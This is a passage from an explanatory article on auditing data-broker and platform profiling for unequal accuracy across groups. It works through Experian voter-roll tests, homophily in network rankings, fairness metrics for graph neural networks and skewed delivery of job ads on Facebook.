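The value of correctly identifying a minor depends on what the restrictions achieve. Limiting messages from strangers protects a 13-year-old from an obvious danger. Other restrictions have drawbacks even for teenagers. EFF argues that time limits don't account for teenagers who use social media for research or activism, and that Meta has used the content rules behind its teen settings to remove information about abortion medication. An adult whom Meta mistakes for a teenager could lose access to the same information.

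Having to prove their age also harms some adults much more than others. A selfie may be a minor nuisance for someone who already posts under their own name, but someone who runs an anonymous account about an abusive employer or discusses an illness with ChatGPT may have to give up the anonymity they relied on. An average value for A hides this difference, and the people with the most to lose are probably among the least likely to appeal.

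Platforms could reduce the conflict by using a different threshold for each restriction. Limiting messages from strangers has little effect on most adults, so a 20% probability that the user is a minor might justify it, while a nightly lockout would need much stronger evidence. Under the Meta settlement, nearly all the restrictions depend on one classification, so an adult just above the threshold is restricted as much as a user who is almost certainly 14.

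## Checking whether some groups are profiled less accurately

An error rate for a whole population can hide large differences between groups. To find out which groups a company profiles worst, an auditor has to calculate coverage and error rates separately for each one.

### How to compare groups

Suppose a platform labels which of 10,000 people are parents. Group A has 9,000 people, group B has 1,000, and 40% of each group are parents.

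| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have a profile (coverage) | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Correctly classified, among people with a profile | 86% | 68% | 85% |
| Parents who don't get the label (false negatives) | 28% | 70% | 32% |
| Non-parents who get the label (false positives) | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The overall figures are close to group A's because nine in ten people belong to group A. The platform misses 70% of the parents in group B, but a company that published only the overall figures would report missing only 32% of parents.

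The auditor needs all four rows. The second row leaves out the 400 people in group B who have no profile. The false-positive rate includes people without a profile, who can't get a false label, so poor coverage makes the rate look better. Among people with a profile, the false-positive rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) recommends publishing the accuracy for the worst-served group next to the accuracy for the whole population. Stating how many people's group is unknown also helps. If people who don't state their race are profiled less accurately than those who do, leaving them out makes the company's profiles look more accurate than they are.

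One broker's data is a poor check on another's. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) compared two brokers' property data with official records of single-family home sales in Cook County, Illinois, from 2018 to 2021. The brokers' data did not show 12% to 15% of these transactions as single-family home sales, and the two brokers mostly made the same mistakes.

An auditor who has no records on individuals can sometimes use totals for places. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (2020) does this for SafeGraph, a company that sells location data from phones. It divides the number of visitors SafeGraph recorded at each place by the true number. Suppose SafeGraph recorded 30 of 100 visitors at one place and only 10 of 100 at another, where the visitors were older. The gap could be because older people are less likely to own smartphones, or because the second place is in a rural area with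 poor reception. The auditor can't tell which from these totals alone.

### Testing Experian with voter records

In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński tested Experian, which until April 2021 let customers upload a list of people and buy information about them.

1. They took names and addresses from North Carolina's public voter rolls, in which voters state their own race, ethnicity and age.
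2. They drew four random samples of 8,930 active voters: Hispanic voters of any race, and non-Hispanic Asian, Black and white voters. All four samples had the same mix of ages.
3. They uploaded the names and addresses, but not the birth dates, and paid $518 for the birth years that Experian had on file.
4. They counted a birth year as correct if Experian had matched the person and not just the household, had marked the age as exact, and was within one year of the voter roll.

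| Voters | No match | Wrong or not exact | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18% | 17% | 64% |
| Black | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| Asian | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 23% | 51% |

With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The differences come from both coverage and accuracy. Among the voters it matched, Experian had the correct birth year for roughly 79% of white voters and 69% of Hispanic voters.

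The middle column includes people whose age Experian marked as an estimate, even if the estimate was right. Counting the right estimates as correct raises the share correct to 71% for white voters and 62% for Hispanic voters, which narrows the gap from 13 to 9 percentage points. Most of the remaining gap comes from people Experian couldn't match.

The samples had the same mix of ages, so age doesn't explain the differences in accuracy between them. Within each group, though, accuracy does vary with age. Experian had the correct birth year for 51% of Hispanic voters overall, 32% of those under 26 and 65% of those over 54. That 33-point gap between younger and older Hispanic voters is larger than any gap between the four groups.

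### What "+82.6%" means

To separate race from age, gender and local poverty, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for the chance that a voter's data was wrong or missing:

log(odds) = −0.405 + 0.602 × Hispanic + 0.438 × Asian + 0.226 × Black − 0.381 × age + 0.099 × poverty − 0.049 × female

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Race, ethnicity and gender are each coded as 1 or 0. Age and the poverty rate of the voter's ZIP code (US postcode) are measured in standard deviations from the average. One standard deviation is 16.3 years for age and 7.3 percentage points for the poverty rate.

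1. For a white man of average age in a ZIP code with average poverty, every term except the first is zero. The odds are e^(−0.405) = 0.667, so the probability is 0.667 / 1.667, or 40%.
2. For a Hispanic man who is otherwise the same, the odds are multiplied by e^0.602 = 1.826, which gives 1.218.
3. The probability is then 1.218 / 2.218, or 55%.

Kaplan and colleagues report the difference as "+82.6%" and describe it as an increase in risk, but it is an increase in the odds. If the risk rose by 82.6%, it would go from 40% to 73%. It actually rises by 15 percentage points, a relative increase of 37%. The raw figures show a similar difference, with wrong or missing data for 36% of white voters and 49% of Hispanic voters, a relative increase of 36%.

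By the same method, the probability is 51% for an Asian man, 46% for a Black man, and 49% for a white man who is 16.3 years younger than average. Living in a ZIP code where poverty is one standard deviation above average raises the probability only from 40% to 42%.

That small effect may understate the role of income, because the researchers knew the poverty rate of each voter's ZIP code but not the voter's own income. Some of the gap the regression attributes to race may therefore reflect income differences between neighbours. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that credit history contributes to the gap, since brokers have less data on people who have never borrowed.

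The regression also has an AUC of only 0.63, so group membership is a weak predictor of whether a particular voter's record is wrong, even though the groups differ clearly on average.

Experian objected that voter rolls can be out of date. The researchers replied that this might lower Experian's measured accuracy but wouldn't create differences between groups. That is true only if outdated entries are equally common in every group. If Hispanic voters had moved more often without updating their registration, more of them would fail to match even if Experian had their new address. Birth years don't go out of date, so the objection applies less to the accuracy figures for matched voters.

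The test covered Experian's marketing data. US law requires the company to keep this data separate from data used for decisions on credit, housing and jobs, but the law doesn't cover identity checks, which may draw on the marketing data. Kaplan and colleagues cite a Covid vaccination programme that used Experian to verify people's identities and turned some of them away.

### Income and "data deserts"

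Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, looked more directly at income, using five field tests and 15 data brokers. People with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile and to have an accurate one. MSI's *Data Deserts and Algorithmic Exclusion* (2023), a summary of a talk by Tucker, adds that brokers also profiled homeowners and more educated people more accurately. It reports more wrong and missing data for people of colour, particularly Hispanic and Asian people. This matches the Experian results but isn't fully independent confirmation, because Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

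Whether people had a white-collar or blue-collar job often made a difference too, as did their race, gender and household arrangements. These effects varied by country, and between brokers' online and offline data. In slides on the research, Neumann and Tucker report that the brokers in the earlier cookie test were more accurate for people in the UK than for people in Australia or New Zealand. An auditor therefore can't assume that a gap found in one country exists in another, or that it is the same size there.

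Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, although they did affect who had a profile. Klein reports in *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles* that more expensive data was no more accurate. A company that finds its data is less accurate for some groups probably can't fix this by switching brokers or paying more.

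The 2024 paper links the income gap to how much data people produce. People with lower incomes tend to spend less time online and own fewer devices, which leaves them in what the paper calls a "data desert". *Algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2023) suggests fragmented records as a second cause. Brokers merge records using names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, but the poorest US households move often, and phone companies reassign almost 35 million numbers a year. If a broker splits one person's records between three profiles, all three will be incomplete.

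Tucker suspects that fragmentation matters more for demographic labels. Wealth, education and home ownership were closely linked to the accuracy of these labels, but less closely to the accuracy of interest labels, which should be affected most when someone browses little. This matters because collecting more data about a person doesn't help if the broker then attaches it to the wrong profile.

### The same label in different states

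A label's accuracy can also vary within a group, depending on where its members live. Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, studied the African American version of the "multicultural affinity" label that Facebook inferred from users' activity. They compared the number of people in their twenties who had this label with census counts of Black residents of the same age. In states where slavery was legal in 1861, the labelled audience was on average 34% larger than the Black population. In other states it was 12% smaller. Without the label, Facebook's audience sizes matched the census in both groups of states.

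The researchers suggest that where Black people are a larger share of the population, they engage more with pages that few non-Black people like, such as those of certain hair-care brands, so software can identify them more easily. In a related test of where Facebook displayed ads, the difference between the two groups of states disappeared once the researchers accounted for the Black share of the local population.

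The researchers conclude that Facebook was better at identifying Black users in the former slave states, but state totals can't establish this. If a state has 100 Black residents and 134 people with the label, at least 34 of the labels are wrong, unless some belong to visitors or duplicate accounts. In a state with 88 labels per 100 Black residents, all 88 could be right, or 60 could be right and 28 wrong. The researchers would have needed to know the race of individual users to calculate sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

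### Guessing gender and race from names

Companies and researchers who don't know people's gender or race often guess it from their names. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared the guesses of four gender tools and four race tools with how 19,924 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals described themselves in a survey. The tools made substantially more errors for some groups than for others.

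*What's in a Name?*, a post about the study, notes that name-based guesses work better for totals than for individuals. In a group of 100 women and 100 men, a tool that mistakes ten women for men and ten men for women counts 100 of each. But if it mistakes ten women for men and only two men for women, it counts 92 women and 108 men. Totals are accurate only when the errors cancel out, which often doesn't happen when the tool makes more errors for one group.

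These errors also affect audits that use names to sort people into groups. Suppose two groups are equally large, a broker covers 90% of one and 60% of the other, and a tool misclassifies 20% of each group as the other. The auditor would measure coverage of 84% and 66%, a gap of 18 percentage points instead of the true 30.

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) questions whether guessing people's traits from their names is valid or ethical. Three of its authors are trans and write that popular tools probably can't interpret their names. A tool that offers only "male" and "female" misclassifies every non-binary person, however much data it has.

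Platforms' own guesses have similar problems. *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) found that Twitter had assigned the wrong gender to 19% of 109 users. A companion paper, *Gendering algorithms in social media* (2021), reports error rates of 8% for straight men, 16% for straight women and 25% for gay men. The sample is too small to establish the size of these differences. If it included 20 gay men, for example, 25% would be five people, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 50%.

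### Comparing recommendations

An auditor can also compare a recommender's accuracy across groups, even if the system assigns no labels. One method is to hide an item that each user later chose and check whether the system's top ten suggestions include it.

Suppose the system succeeds for 30% of 9,000 younger users and 20% of 1,000 older ones, an average of 29%. A new version succeeds for 32% of the younger users and 15% of the older ones. The average rises to 30.3%, so a company that looked only at the average would adopt the new version, even though it makes recommendations worse for older users.

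Older users may have shorter histories, so an auditor who finds that they get worse recommendations than younger users should also compare older and younger users with similar amounts of recorded activity. If the gap disappears in that comparison, a lack of data probably explains it, but older users as a group still get worse recommendations. The auditor should use ages that people have stated, because ages guessed from behaviour may be least accurate for the people who get the worst recommendations.

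### Missing data or unwanted attention

Most criticism of profiling assumes that companies know too much about people. Tucker argues that for poorer people, missing and inaccurate data may be the more pressing problem, and that privacy laws therefore mostly help the better-off. The argument starts from a standard prediction formula:

Y = Xβ + ε

To predict an outcome, such as whether someone will repay a loan, a system applies weights learned from other people to the data on that person. Critics of biased algorithms usually worry about the weights. Tucker worries about people whose data is missing. The system makes no prediction for them, so they may never get the loan. An audit that only compares predictions would overlook these people.

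*Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) proposes that laws on algorithmic bias should also cover missing predictions. US credit scores, for example, usually count mortgage payments but not rent, so years of paying rent on time don't raise a tenant's score. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses the credit records of 50 million people to estimate that making credit scores as precise for disadvantaged groups as for others would roughly halve the gap in loan approval rates.

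Accurate profiles can also harm people. *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data*, by Madden, Gilman and colleagues, examines how data collection and predictive analytics make low-income Americans vulnerable. The same accurate profile that helps a lender offer someone a fair loan can help a seller of overpriced loans find people who are short of money. In *Young, lower-class, and algorithmically persuaded* (2025), a survey of 1,200 people aged 16 to 25, those from poorer backgrounds reported seeing more ads promising easy income. Their reports can't show whether platforms had inferred that they were poor or had responded only to their earlier clicks.

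Tucker agrees in part, because missing data can protect people from a government that wants to find them. The 2025 proposal gives the example of software that US immigration authorities use to identify undocumented people. The proposal therefore covers only predictions that benefit the person, and it exempts people who chose not to leave data.

That limit is hard to apply because the same data can help one person and harm another. A record of rent payments may help a tenant who pays on time get a loan, but it could count against one who fell behind. The research on brokers also measured only how often data was missing or wrong, so it can't show whether poorer people suffer more from missing data or from surveillance. Some suffer from both. For 23% of Hispanic voters in the Experian test, the company had a matching record but a wrong or uncertain birth year, so these people were in its database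 without the benefits of an accurate record.

An organisation can help people who lack a profile by collecting more data or by no longer requiring a profile. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the vaccination problem ended when providers began giving the vaccine to everyone who wanted it, whether or not a broker could confirm who they were.

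## How network structure and training disadvantage smaller groups

A company can profile members of a group badly even when its records on them are complete and correct, because of how its software combines those records. Averaging over a person's friends, training models to minimize total error, and ranking people by their connections can each disadvantage smaller groups.

### Averaging over friends

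A graph neural network mixes each user's data with that of the user's friends. Suppose a system codes a preference for films in a minority language as +1 and for films in the majority language as −1. Del, who belongs to the minority, has two minority friends and eight majority friends. A layer that weights all 11 people equally gives Del this score:

(1 + 2 − 8) / 11 = −5/11, or about −0.45

If the system sorts people by whether their score is above or below zero, it groups Del with the majority and recommends the wrong films, even though every record is correct.

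Homophily can reverse the result. If Del had five minority friends out of ten, the score would be (1 + 5 − 5) / 11, or 0.09. Suppose the minority is 20% of the population, everyone has ten friends, and people mix at random. Then only 3% of minority members have five or more minority friends, so the system misclassifies the other 97%, compared with 0.6% of the majority. If 60% of minority members' friends were also in the minority, the system would misclassify only 17% of minority members. The method therefore does worst for members of small groups whose friends are mostly outside the group.

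Moving the cut-off below zero helps only a little. A majority member with the same friends as Del scores −0.64, so a cut-off of −0.55 separates the two. But replacing one majority friend with a minority friend changes a score by 0.18, as much as changing Del's own preference would, because Del's own record has the same weight as one friend's.

A real network learns how much weight to give a user's own data, but it applies the same weights to everyone. In *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023) trace bias to the connections between people, the data on each person and the averaging itself. They consider bias from the averaging much harder to correct than bias in ordinary data.

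### Traits that were never an input

Averaging friends' data can also put race or gender into a user's vector when neither was an input. Suppose 30% of a minority and 2% of the majority follow a certain singer. If a user has ten friends, the expected share of them who follow the singer is 19% if six are in the minority and 5% if only one is. Two users with these different sets of friends can therefore have different vectors even if neither follows the singer. Training will keep the difference if it helps to predict clicks.

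An auditor can test for this with a simple classifier, often called a probe.

1. Collect the vectors of users who have stated the trait.
2. Train a logistic regression on some of these users to predict the trait from the vector.
3. Calculate the AUC on the rest. A value near 0.5 means the classifier found nothing.
4. Shuffle the traits among the users and repeat, to see how far chance alone moves the AUC.

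The Facebook Likes study described earlier was in effect such a test, because its model could distinguish African American from white volunteers using only their Likes.

Vectors can encode a trait even when the AUC is low. Suppose women's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the two numbers, and no choice of weights gives an AUC above 0.5 here. A classifier that can multiply the numbers separates men from women perfectly, so auditors should also try a more flexible classifier than logistic regression. A high AUC shows that the information is available, but not that a recommender uses it. The information is a risk even if the platform ignores it, because hackers can use such vectors to infer people's attributes and friendships, as Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph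 Neural Networks*.

Chen, Rossi and colleagues also propose a check that needs no vectors. It measures how mixed a user's friends are by their entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of friends in each group, and an even split between two groups gives a score of 1. A woman whose friends are 55% female scores 0.99, but her friends' friends may still reveal her gender, as at Amherst College. The survey is therefore too optimistic when it treats a score of 1 as completely fair because the friends reveal nothing about the user.

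### Training on total error

Suppose 900 users who watch videos at 3 a.m. can't sleep, and so are more likely than usual to click on ads for sleep aids. Another 100 are awake because they work nights, and are less likely to click. The best weight for this signal is +1 for the first group and −1 for the night workers, but the model has a single weight, w:

total error = 900 × (w − 1)² + 100 × (w + 1)²

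The total is smallest at w = 0.8, where the error is 0.04 for each person who can't sleep and 3.24 for each night worker, 81 times as much. Setting w to 0 would make the errors equal but raise the average error from 0.36 to 1, so a company that judges its model by average error will choose 0.8.

Activity matters as well as group size. If the people who can't sleep each log twice as many actions as the night workers, the best weight rises to 0.89 and the night workers' error to 3.59. A larger model could avoid the conflict by learning a separate weight for each group if other data distinguishes them, but it would still have only 100 night workers to learn from.

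### Popular items

The same arithmetic favours popular items. Suppose 90% of users belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority. Half the majority would choose film X, half the minority would choose film Y, and nobody would choose the other group's film. If the system can't tell the groups apart and recommends one film to everyone, X satisfies 45% of all users and Y satisfies 5%. Recommending X therefore satisfies more users, but nobody in the minority.

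Chizari, Shoeibi and Moreno-García (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of Bias Amplification in Graph Neural Network Approaches*, describe how the feedback loop explained earlier strengthens this popularity bias. The bias can also arise in another way in graph-based recommenders, because a popular item connects to many users and so is included in many of their averages. Chizari and colleagues cite evidence that graph structures can amplify unfairness and other social biases.

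Common measures of popularity bias include the average popularity of recommended items and the Gini index, which is 0 when a system recommends every item equally often and approaches 1 when it recommends only a few. Neither shows which groups are disadvantaged, however. For example, the Gini index would stay the same if a system swapped the exposure of a neglected majority film and a neglected minority film. An auditor can instead compare the popularity of the items recommended to each group with the popularity of the items its members choose themselves.

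### Group size and homophily

People compete for attention too, and platforms often rank them by their connections. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, studied how this affects minorities. In their model, newcomers join a network one at a time and link to existing accounts:

probability of linking to account i = h_i × k_i / Σ (h_l × k_l)

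Here k is the number of links an account already has, so popular accounts attract more new links. The factor h_i equals h if the account is in the newcomer's own group and 1 − h if it is not. At h = 0.5 newcomers ignore group membership, and at h = 1 they link only to their own group.

In a network of 100 equally connected accounts, with 20 in the minority and h at 0.8, a majority newcomer gives the minority accounts a total weight of 20 × 0.2 = 4 and the majority accounts 80 × 0.8 = 64, so the chance of a link to the minority is 6%. For a minority newcomer, the two weights are equal and the chance is 50%. Since 80% of newcomers belong to the majority, minority accounts receive 15% of the first new links. Accounts with more links attract new ones faster, so the minority's share eventually settles at about 12%.

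| h | Minority's share of the first new links |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 15% |
| 1 | 20% |

The preprint *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) shows the same pattern in simulations. A 20% minority held more than 40% of all links when people linked only to the other group, but less than 20% when homophily, the preference for linking within one's own group, was moderate or strong. The minority's share was lowest at a homophily (h) of about 0.8. It returned to 20% at 1, where people link only within their own group and the two groups no longer compete for links. The shortfall was largest among the most connected accounts.

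Real networks broadly fitted the model. In a network of sexual contacts, where links cross between groups, the minority was over-represented among the most connected people. In a scientific collaboration network with moderate homophily, women's share of the most connected scientists was at or below their share of the whole network. In a highly homophilic network of physics citations, the smaller field was strongly under-represented among the most connected papers.

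Full recovery at h = 1 is a poor remedy because it leaves the groups with no contact. *Stronger together?* (2024) uses the term "homophily trap" for cases in which members of a minority reduce their opportunities in the network by linking more to each other.

### Women's visibility on Instagram

Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018) tested whether recommendations widen such gaps. Their data, collected before Instagram suggested accounts to follow, covered likes and comments from about 550,000 users, 54% of them women. Men were 1.2 times as likely to engage with men's photos as with women's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with other women's photos as with men's (Martineau, 2018, *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*).

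The researchers then applied two standard recommendation methods to this network. A random walk of length two picks a friend of a friend. The Adamic-Adar index scores two people by their shared connections, giving more weight to those who have few connections. Women made up 48% of the accounts with at least ten connections in the original data, but only 36% of those that Adamic-Adar would recommend to at least ten users and 30% of those that the random walk would. Martineau describes these figures as percentages of women, but the 48% for women is paired with 52% for men, which suggests that they are shares of accounts.

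The effect at the very top is less certain. Martineau reports that women made up 54% of the top 0.1% of accounts before recommendations, and Mock (2018), in *How algorithms pick winners and losers*, reports 52%. But Stoica (2023), in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*, states that women's share falls as popularity rises. Martineau and Mock both report that women received only 26% of the recommendations at that level.

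The researchers' mathematical model explains why gaps grow among the most connected accounts. The number of accounts with at least x connections falls roughly as 1/x^a, and the exponent a is larger for the disadvantaged group, so its count falls faster. Recommendations widen the difference between the two exponents. The table shows women's share of accounts at higher levels, assuming equal numbers of men and women have at least one connection.

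| Connections | Women's exponent higher by 0.1 | Women's exponent higher by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 44% | 39% |
| At least 1,000 | 33% | 20% |

When both groups are equally homophilic, the model predicts an advantage for the larger group, which on Instagram was women. Stoica shows that unequal homophily can reverse this advantage, and men's stronger preference for their own group fits that explanation.

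A reader of The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) objected that the recommendations could be fair, because people may follow accounts for the quality of their pictures. Picture quality might explain part of the original gap, but the recommendations widened the gap without any change in the pictures. A stronger limitation is that the researchers simulated the recommendations, and Instagram's own system, which is secret, may behave differently.

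*Link recommendations* (2022) describes similar research on Twitter, which found that users perceived as women face barriers to equal visibility. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites research on this "glass ceiling" alongside the Instagram study.

### When a minority gains

Smaller groups aren't always at a disadvantage. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* examined PageRank, which ranks an account highly if highly ranked accounts link to it, and a "who to follow" recommender. When both groups are homophilic, meaning their members tend to link to their own group, a minority can be fairly represented if its homophily is stronger than the majority's.

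*Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021) simulated many rounds in which a system recommends friends of friends, users accept or reject them, and the system retrains on the new network. According to Chizari and colleagues, strongly homophilic minorities received too much exposure, while heterophilic minorities, whose members link mostly to the other group, received too little.

This seems to contradict Karimi and colleagues, who found that heterophily helps minorities. The difference may come from the recommendation step. If everyone links only to the other group, a friend of a friend is always in one's own group. A 20% minority then holds half of all link ends, but a system that recommends friends of friends recommends its members only to each other. Heterophily can therefore give a minority more links and still put it at a disadvantage in recommendations.

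### Fairness tests of graph neural networks

Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis*, tested two graph neural networks for user profiling, CatGCN and RHGN, on four data sets. Purificato's dissertation, *Fairness Analysis of Graph Neural Networks for Behavioral User Modeling* (2025), covers the same subject.

| Data set | Users | Attribute predicted | Age groups |
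|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (shopping) | 166,958 | Spending level | 7 |
| JD (shopping) | 38,322 | Spending level | 5 |
| Pokec (Slovak social network) | 13,504 | Field of work | 5 |
| NBA (basketball players) | 403 | Salary | 3 |

They compared age groups by four measures:

- **Statistical parity:** the same share of each group gets the label.
- **Equal opportunity:** sensitivity is the same in each group.
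- **Overall accuracy equality:** the share of correct results among people with the trait, plus the share among people without it, is the same.
- **Treatment equality:** the false-positive rate divided by the false-negative rate is the same.

Treatment equality can hide large differences between groups. A group with error rates of 10% and 20% has the same ratio, 0.5, as a group with error rates of 1% and 2%.

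On Alibaba's data, which age group was disadvantaged depended on the model. Sensitivity for one half of the age range was 14 percentage points higher than for the other with CatGCN, but 13 points lower with RHGN. Researchers often report only the size of such a gap, which hides this reversal.

Researchers also often merge the age groups into two. Of the 32 comparisons, 15 looked fair with two groups, but 14 of those showed differences between finer groups. On JD's data, treatment equality suggested that CatGCN favoured users over 35, but within that group, a subgroup containing half of all users was at a disadvantage. A correction in favour of younger users would have made that disadvantage worse.

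Merging age groups can also exaggerate a gap. In one example using Alibaba data, RHGN labelled 89% of users in the first four age groups and 80% in the last three as medium or high spenders. These figures match plain averages of the group scores, which count a group with 0.01% of users, about 17 people, as much as one with 31%. Weighting the groups by size gives 88% and 87%. Elsewhere in the article, the gap for the same network and data is two points.

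The significance tests compare 40 training runs on the same data, so they show that a difference persists when the networks are retrained, but not whether it would appear among other users. On Pokec, the networks predicted the detailed field of work correctly for about 45% of users, while always guessing the most common field would have been correct for 48%.

Alibaba numbers its age groups without stating the ages, so the results can't show whether RHGN disadvantages younger or older shoppers. A difference in predicted spending may also reflect a real difference in spending, which statistical parity ignores. The Alibaba and JD data include gender, but the tests compare only age groups, so they could miss a problem that affects only older women.

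## Testing whether profiles steer ads and jobs unequally

A profile can keep someone from hearing about a job in two ways. It may be wrong, as when a system infers that a licensed driver has no licence. It may also predict behaviour accurately and still exclude people. If women click on ads for lumber jobs less often than men do, a platform that optimizes for clicks will show women fewer of those ads, and a woman who would have applied may never see one. Better data can correct the wrong inference, but it can also widen the gap in who sees the ads.

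Neither the woman nor the employer is likely to notice. Facebook users can remove some of the interests the company has assigned to them, but *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) points out that they can't control inferences that they are *not* interested in something.

Early criticism focused on advertisers. In 2016, ProPublica journalists placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", and Facebook later stopped housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting by age, gender or postcode. But those limits apply only to the audience an advertiser requests, and the platform then decides who in that audience sees the ad.

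### How an auction skews an audience

Whenever Facebook has space for an ad, it holds an auction among the ads that target the user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Suppose a lumber company targets all adults, bids $1 per click and has a quality score of 0.01. If the platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, the ad is worth 0.04 in an auction for a man and 0.03 in one for a woman. If it always competes against a rival ad worth 0.035, only men will see it.

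In real auctions, the values of rival ads vary. If the best rival's value is spread evenly between 0.02 and 0.05, the lumber ad wins 67% of the auctions for men and 33% of those for women. Men are then twice as likely to see the ad, even though they are only 1.5 times as likely to click on it.

Other advertisers' bids can also skew an audience. Lambrecht and Tucker found that ads for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although women clicked on them more often. They suspected that women cost more to reach. Ali and colleagues tested this by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men among the people reached fell from more than 55% at the lowest budgets to less than 45% at high budgets. An employer with a small budget may therefore reach fewer women than men without intending to.

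### Same audience, different ads

To isolate Facebook's own predictions, Ali and colleagues ran ads at the same time, with the same budget (usually $20 a day), target audience and goal of getting clicks. Only the ads' content and the linked page differed. All the ads faced the same competition, so competition alone couldn't explain why one reached more men than another.

The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% men, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% women. Most of the difference came from the picture. With only a link and a blank image, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% men and the cosmetics ad's was 40%, and adding text and a headline barely changed these shares. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the gender makeup of the two audiences almost reversed within an hour, although the rates at which men and women clicked had not changed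 significantly.

They then made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, men made up about 60% of the audience for ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male subjects, and about 45% for ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically female subjects. Nobody could have reacted to a picture they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would respond. Those predictions may still have come from users' past reactions to similar pictures.

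### Measuring race through voter lists

Facebook tells advertisers the age and gender of the people an ad reached, but not their race. Ali and colleagues worked around this in four steps.

1. They took North Carolina's voter rolls, which record each voter's race.
2. They divided the state's main media markets into two sets, one with Raleigh and Wilmington and the other with Charlotte and Greensboro.
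3. They uploaded about 900,000 white voters from the first set and 900,000 Black voters from the second as a single target audience.
4. They counted anyone the ad reached in the first set as white and anyone in the second as Black. About 10% of deliveries fell outside both sets, so the researchers could not classify them.

They advertised 11 kinds of job to this audience for 24 hours, with five pictures for each job. The table shows some of the largest skews.

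| Job advertised | Who saw the ads |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Janitor | over 65% women, over 75% Black |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |

The racial figures for jobs, unlike the gender figures, could reflect where people lived, because all the white voters lived in one set of places and all the Black voters in the other. If people in Charlotte were keener on taxi jobs than people in Raleigh, whatever their race, the difference would look like a racial skew.

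For housing ads, the researchers removed the problem by running each ad twice, the second time with white voters from the Charlotte set and Black voters from the Raleigh set. The audience was about 73% Black for luxury rental ads and 51% Black for ads for cheap houses to buy. An ad for Google with no housing content had about the same audience as the luxury rentals, so the even split was the unusual result. Black and white voters may differ in how many use Facebook and when, so only the gap between two ads is evidence of skew, not an ad's distance from 50%.

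Ali and colleagues spent just over $8,500 and tested only their own ads. They can't say how job or housing ads in general reach people, or which feature of an ad caused the skew.

### Whether skew only reflects interest

Facebook argued in court that advertisers alone decide when, where and how their ads appear. Ali and colleagues call this misleading, because the ads they ran reached very different people even though they chose the same audience each time.

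A more serious defence is that people have different interests and a platform serves them by following those interests. In the same study, an ad for the year's best country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while the audience for a hip-hop albums ad was 13% white. The researchers accept that the system may be working as intended in this case.

The lumber example shows why jobs are different. If the company buys 2,000 ad views and splits them equally, 30 men and 20 women click. If 90% of the views go to men, 54 men and 4 women click. The company gets 58 clicks instead of 50, but 16 women who would have clicked never see the ad. The platform profits from the skew because men are more interested on average, even though some of the women left out were interested too.

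Platforms could also argue that they send job ads to the people best qualified for them. US employment law allows preferences based on genuine job requirements, though it is unclear whether that law covers ad platforms. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, using pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery driver jobs at the pizza chain Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at the grocery service Instacart, where most are women.

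The researchers ran both ads at the same time and targeted the same audience, so if more men than women were online, both ads would reach more men and the comparison would still work. If delivery depended only on qualifications, the two ads should reach similar groups of people. On Facebook, the groups reached differed significantly by gender. The researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn, but LinkedIn doesn't report the gender of an ad's audience, which makes a skew harder to measure.

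This result counts against the qualifications defence but not against the argument from interest, because women might prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza. To test whether they do, a platform would have to show both ads to a random sample of users and compare who clicks. Only the platform can easily do this, because an outside advertiser can't switch off the platform's predictions.

### Lookalikes without age, gender or postcode

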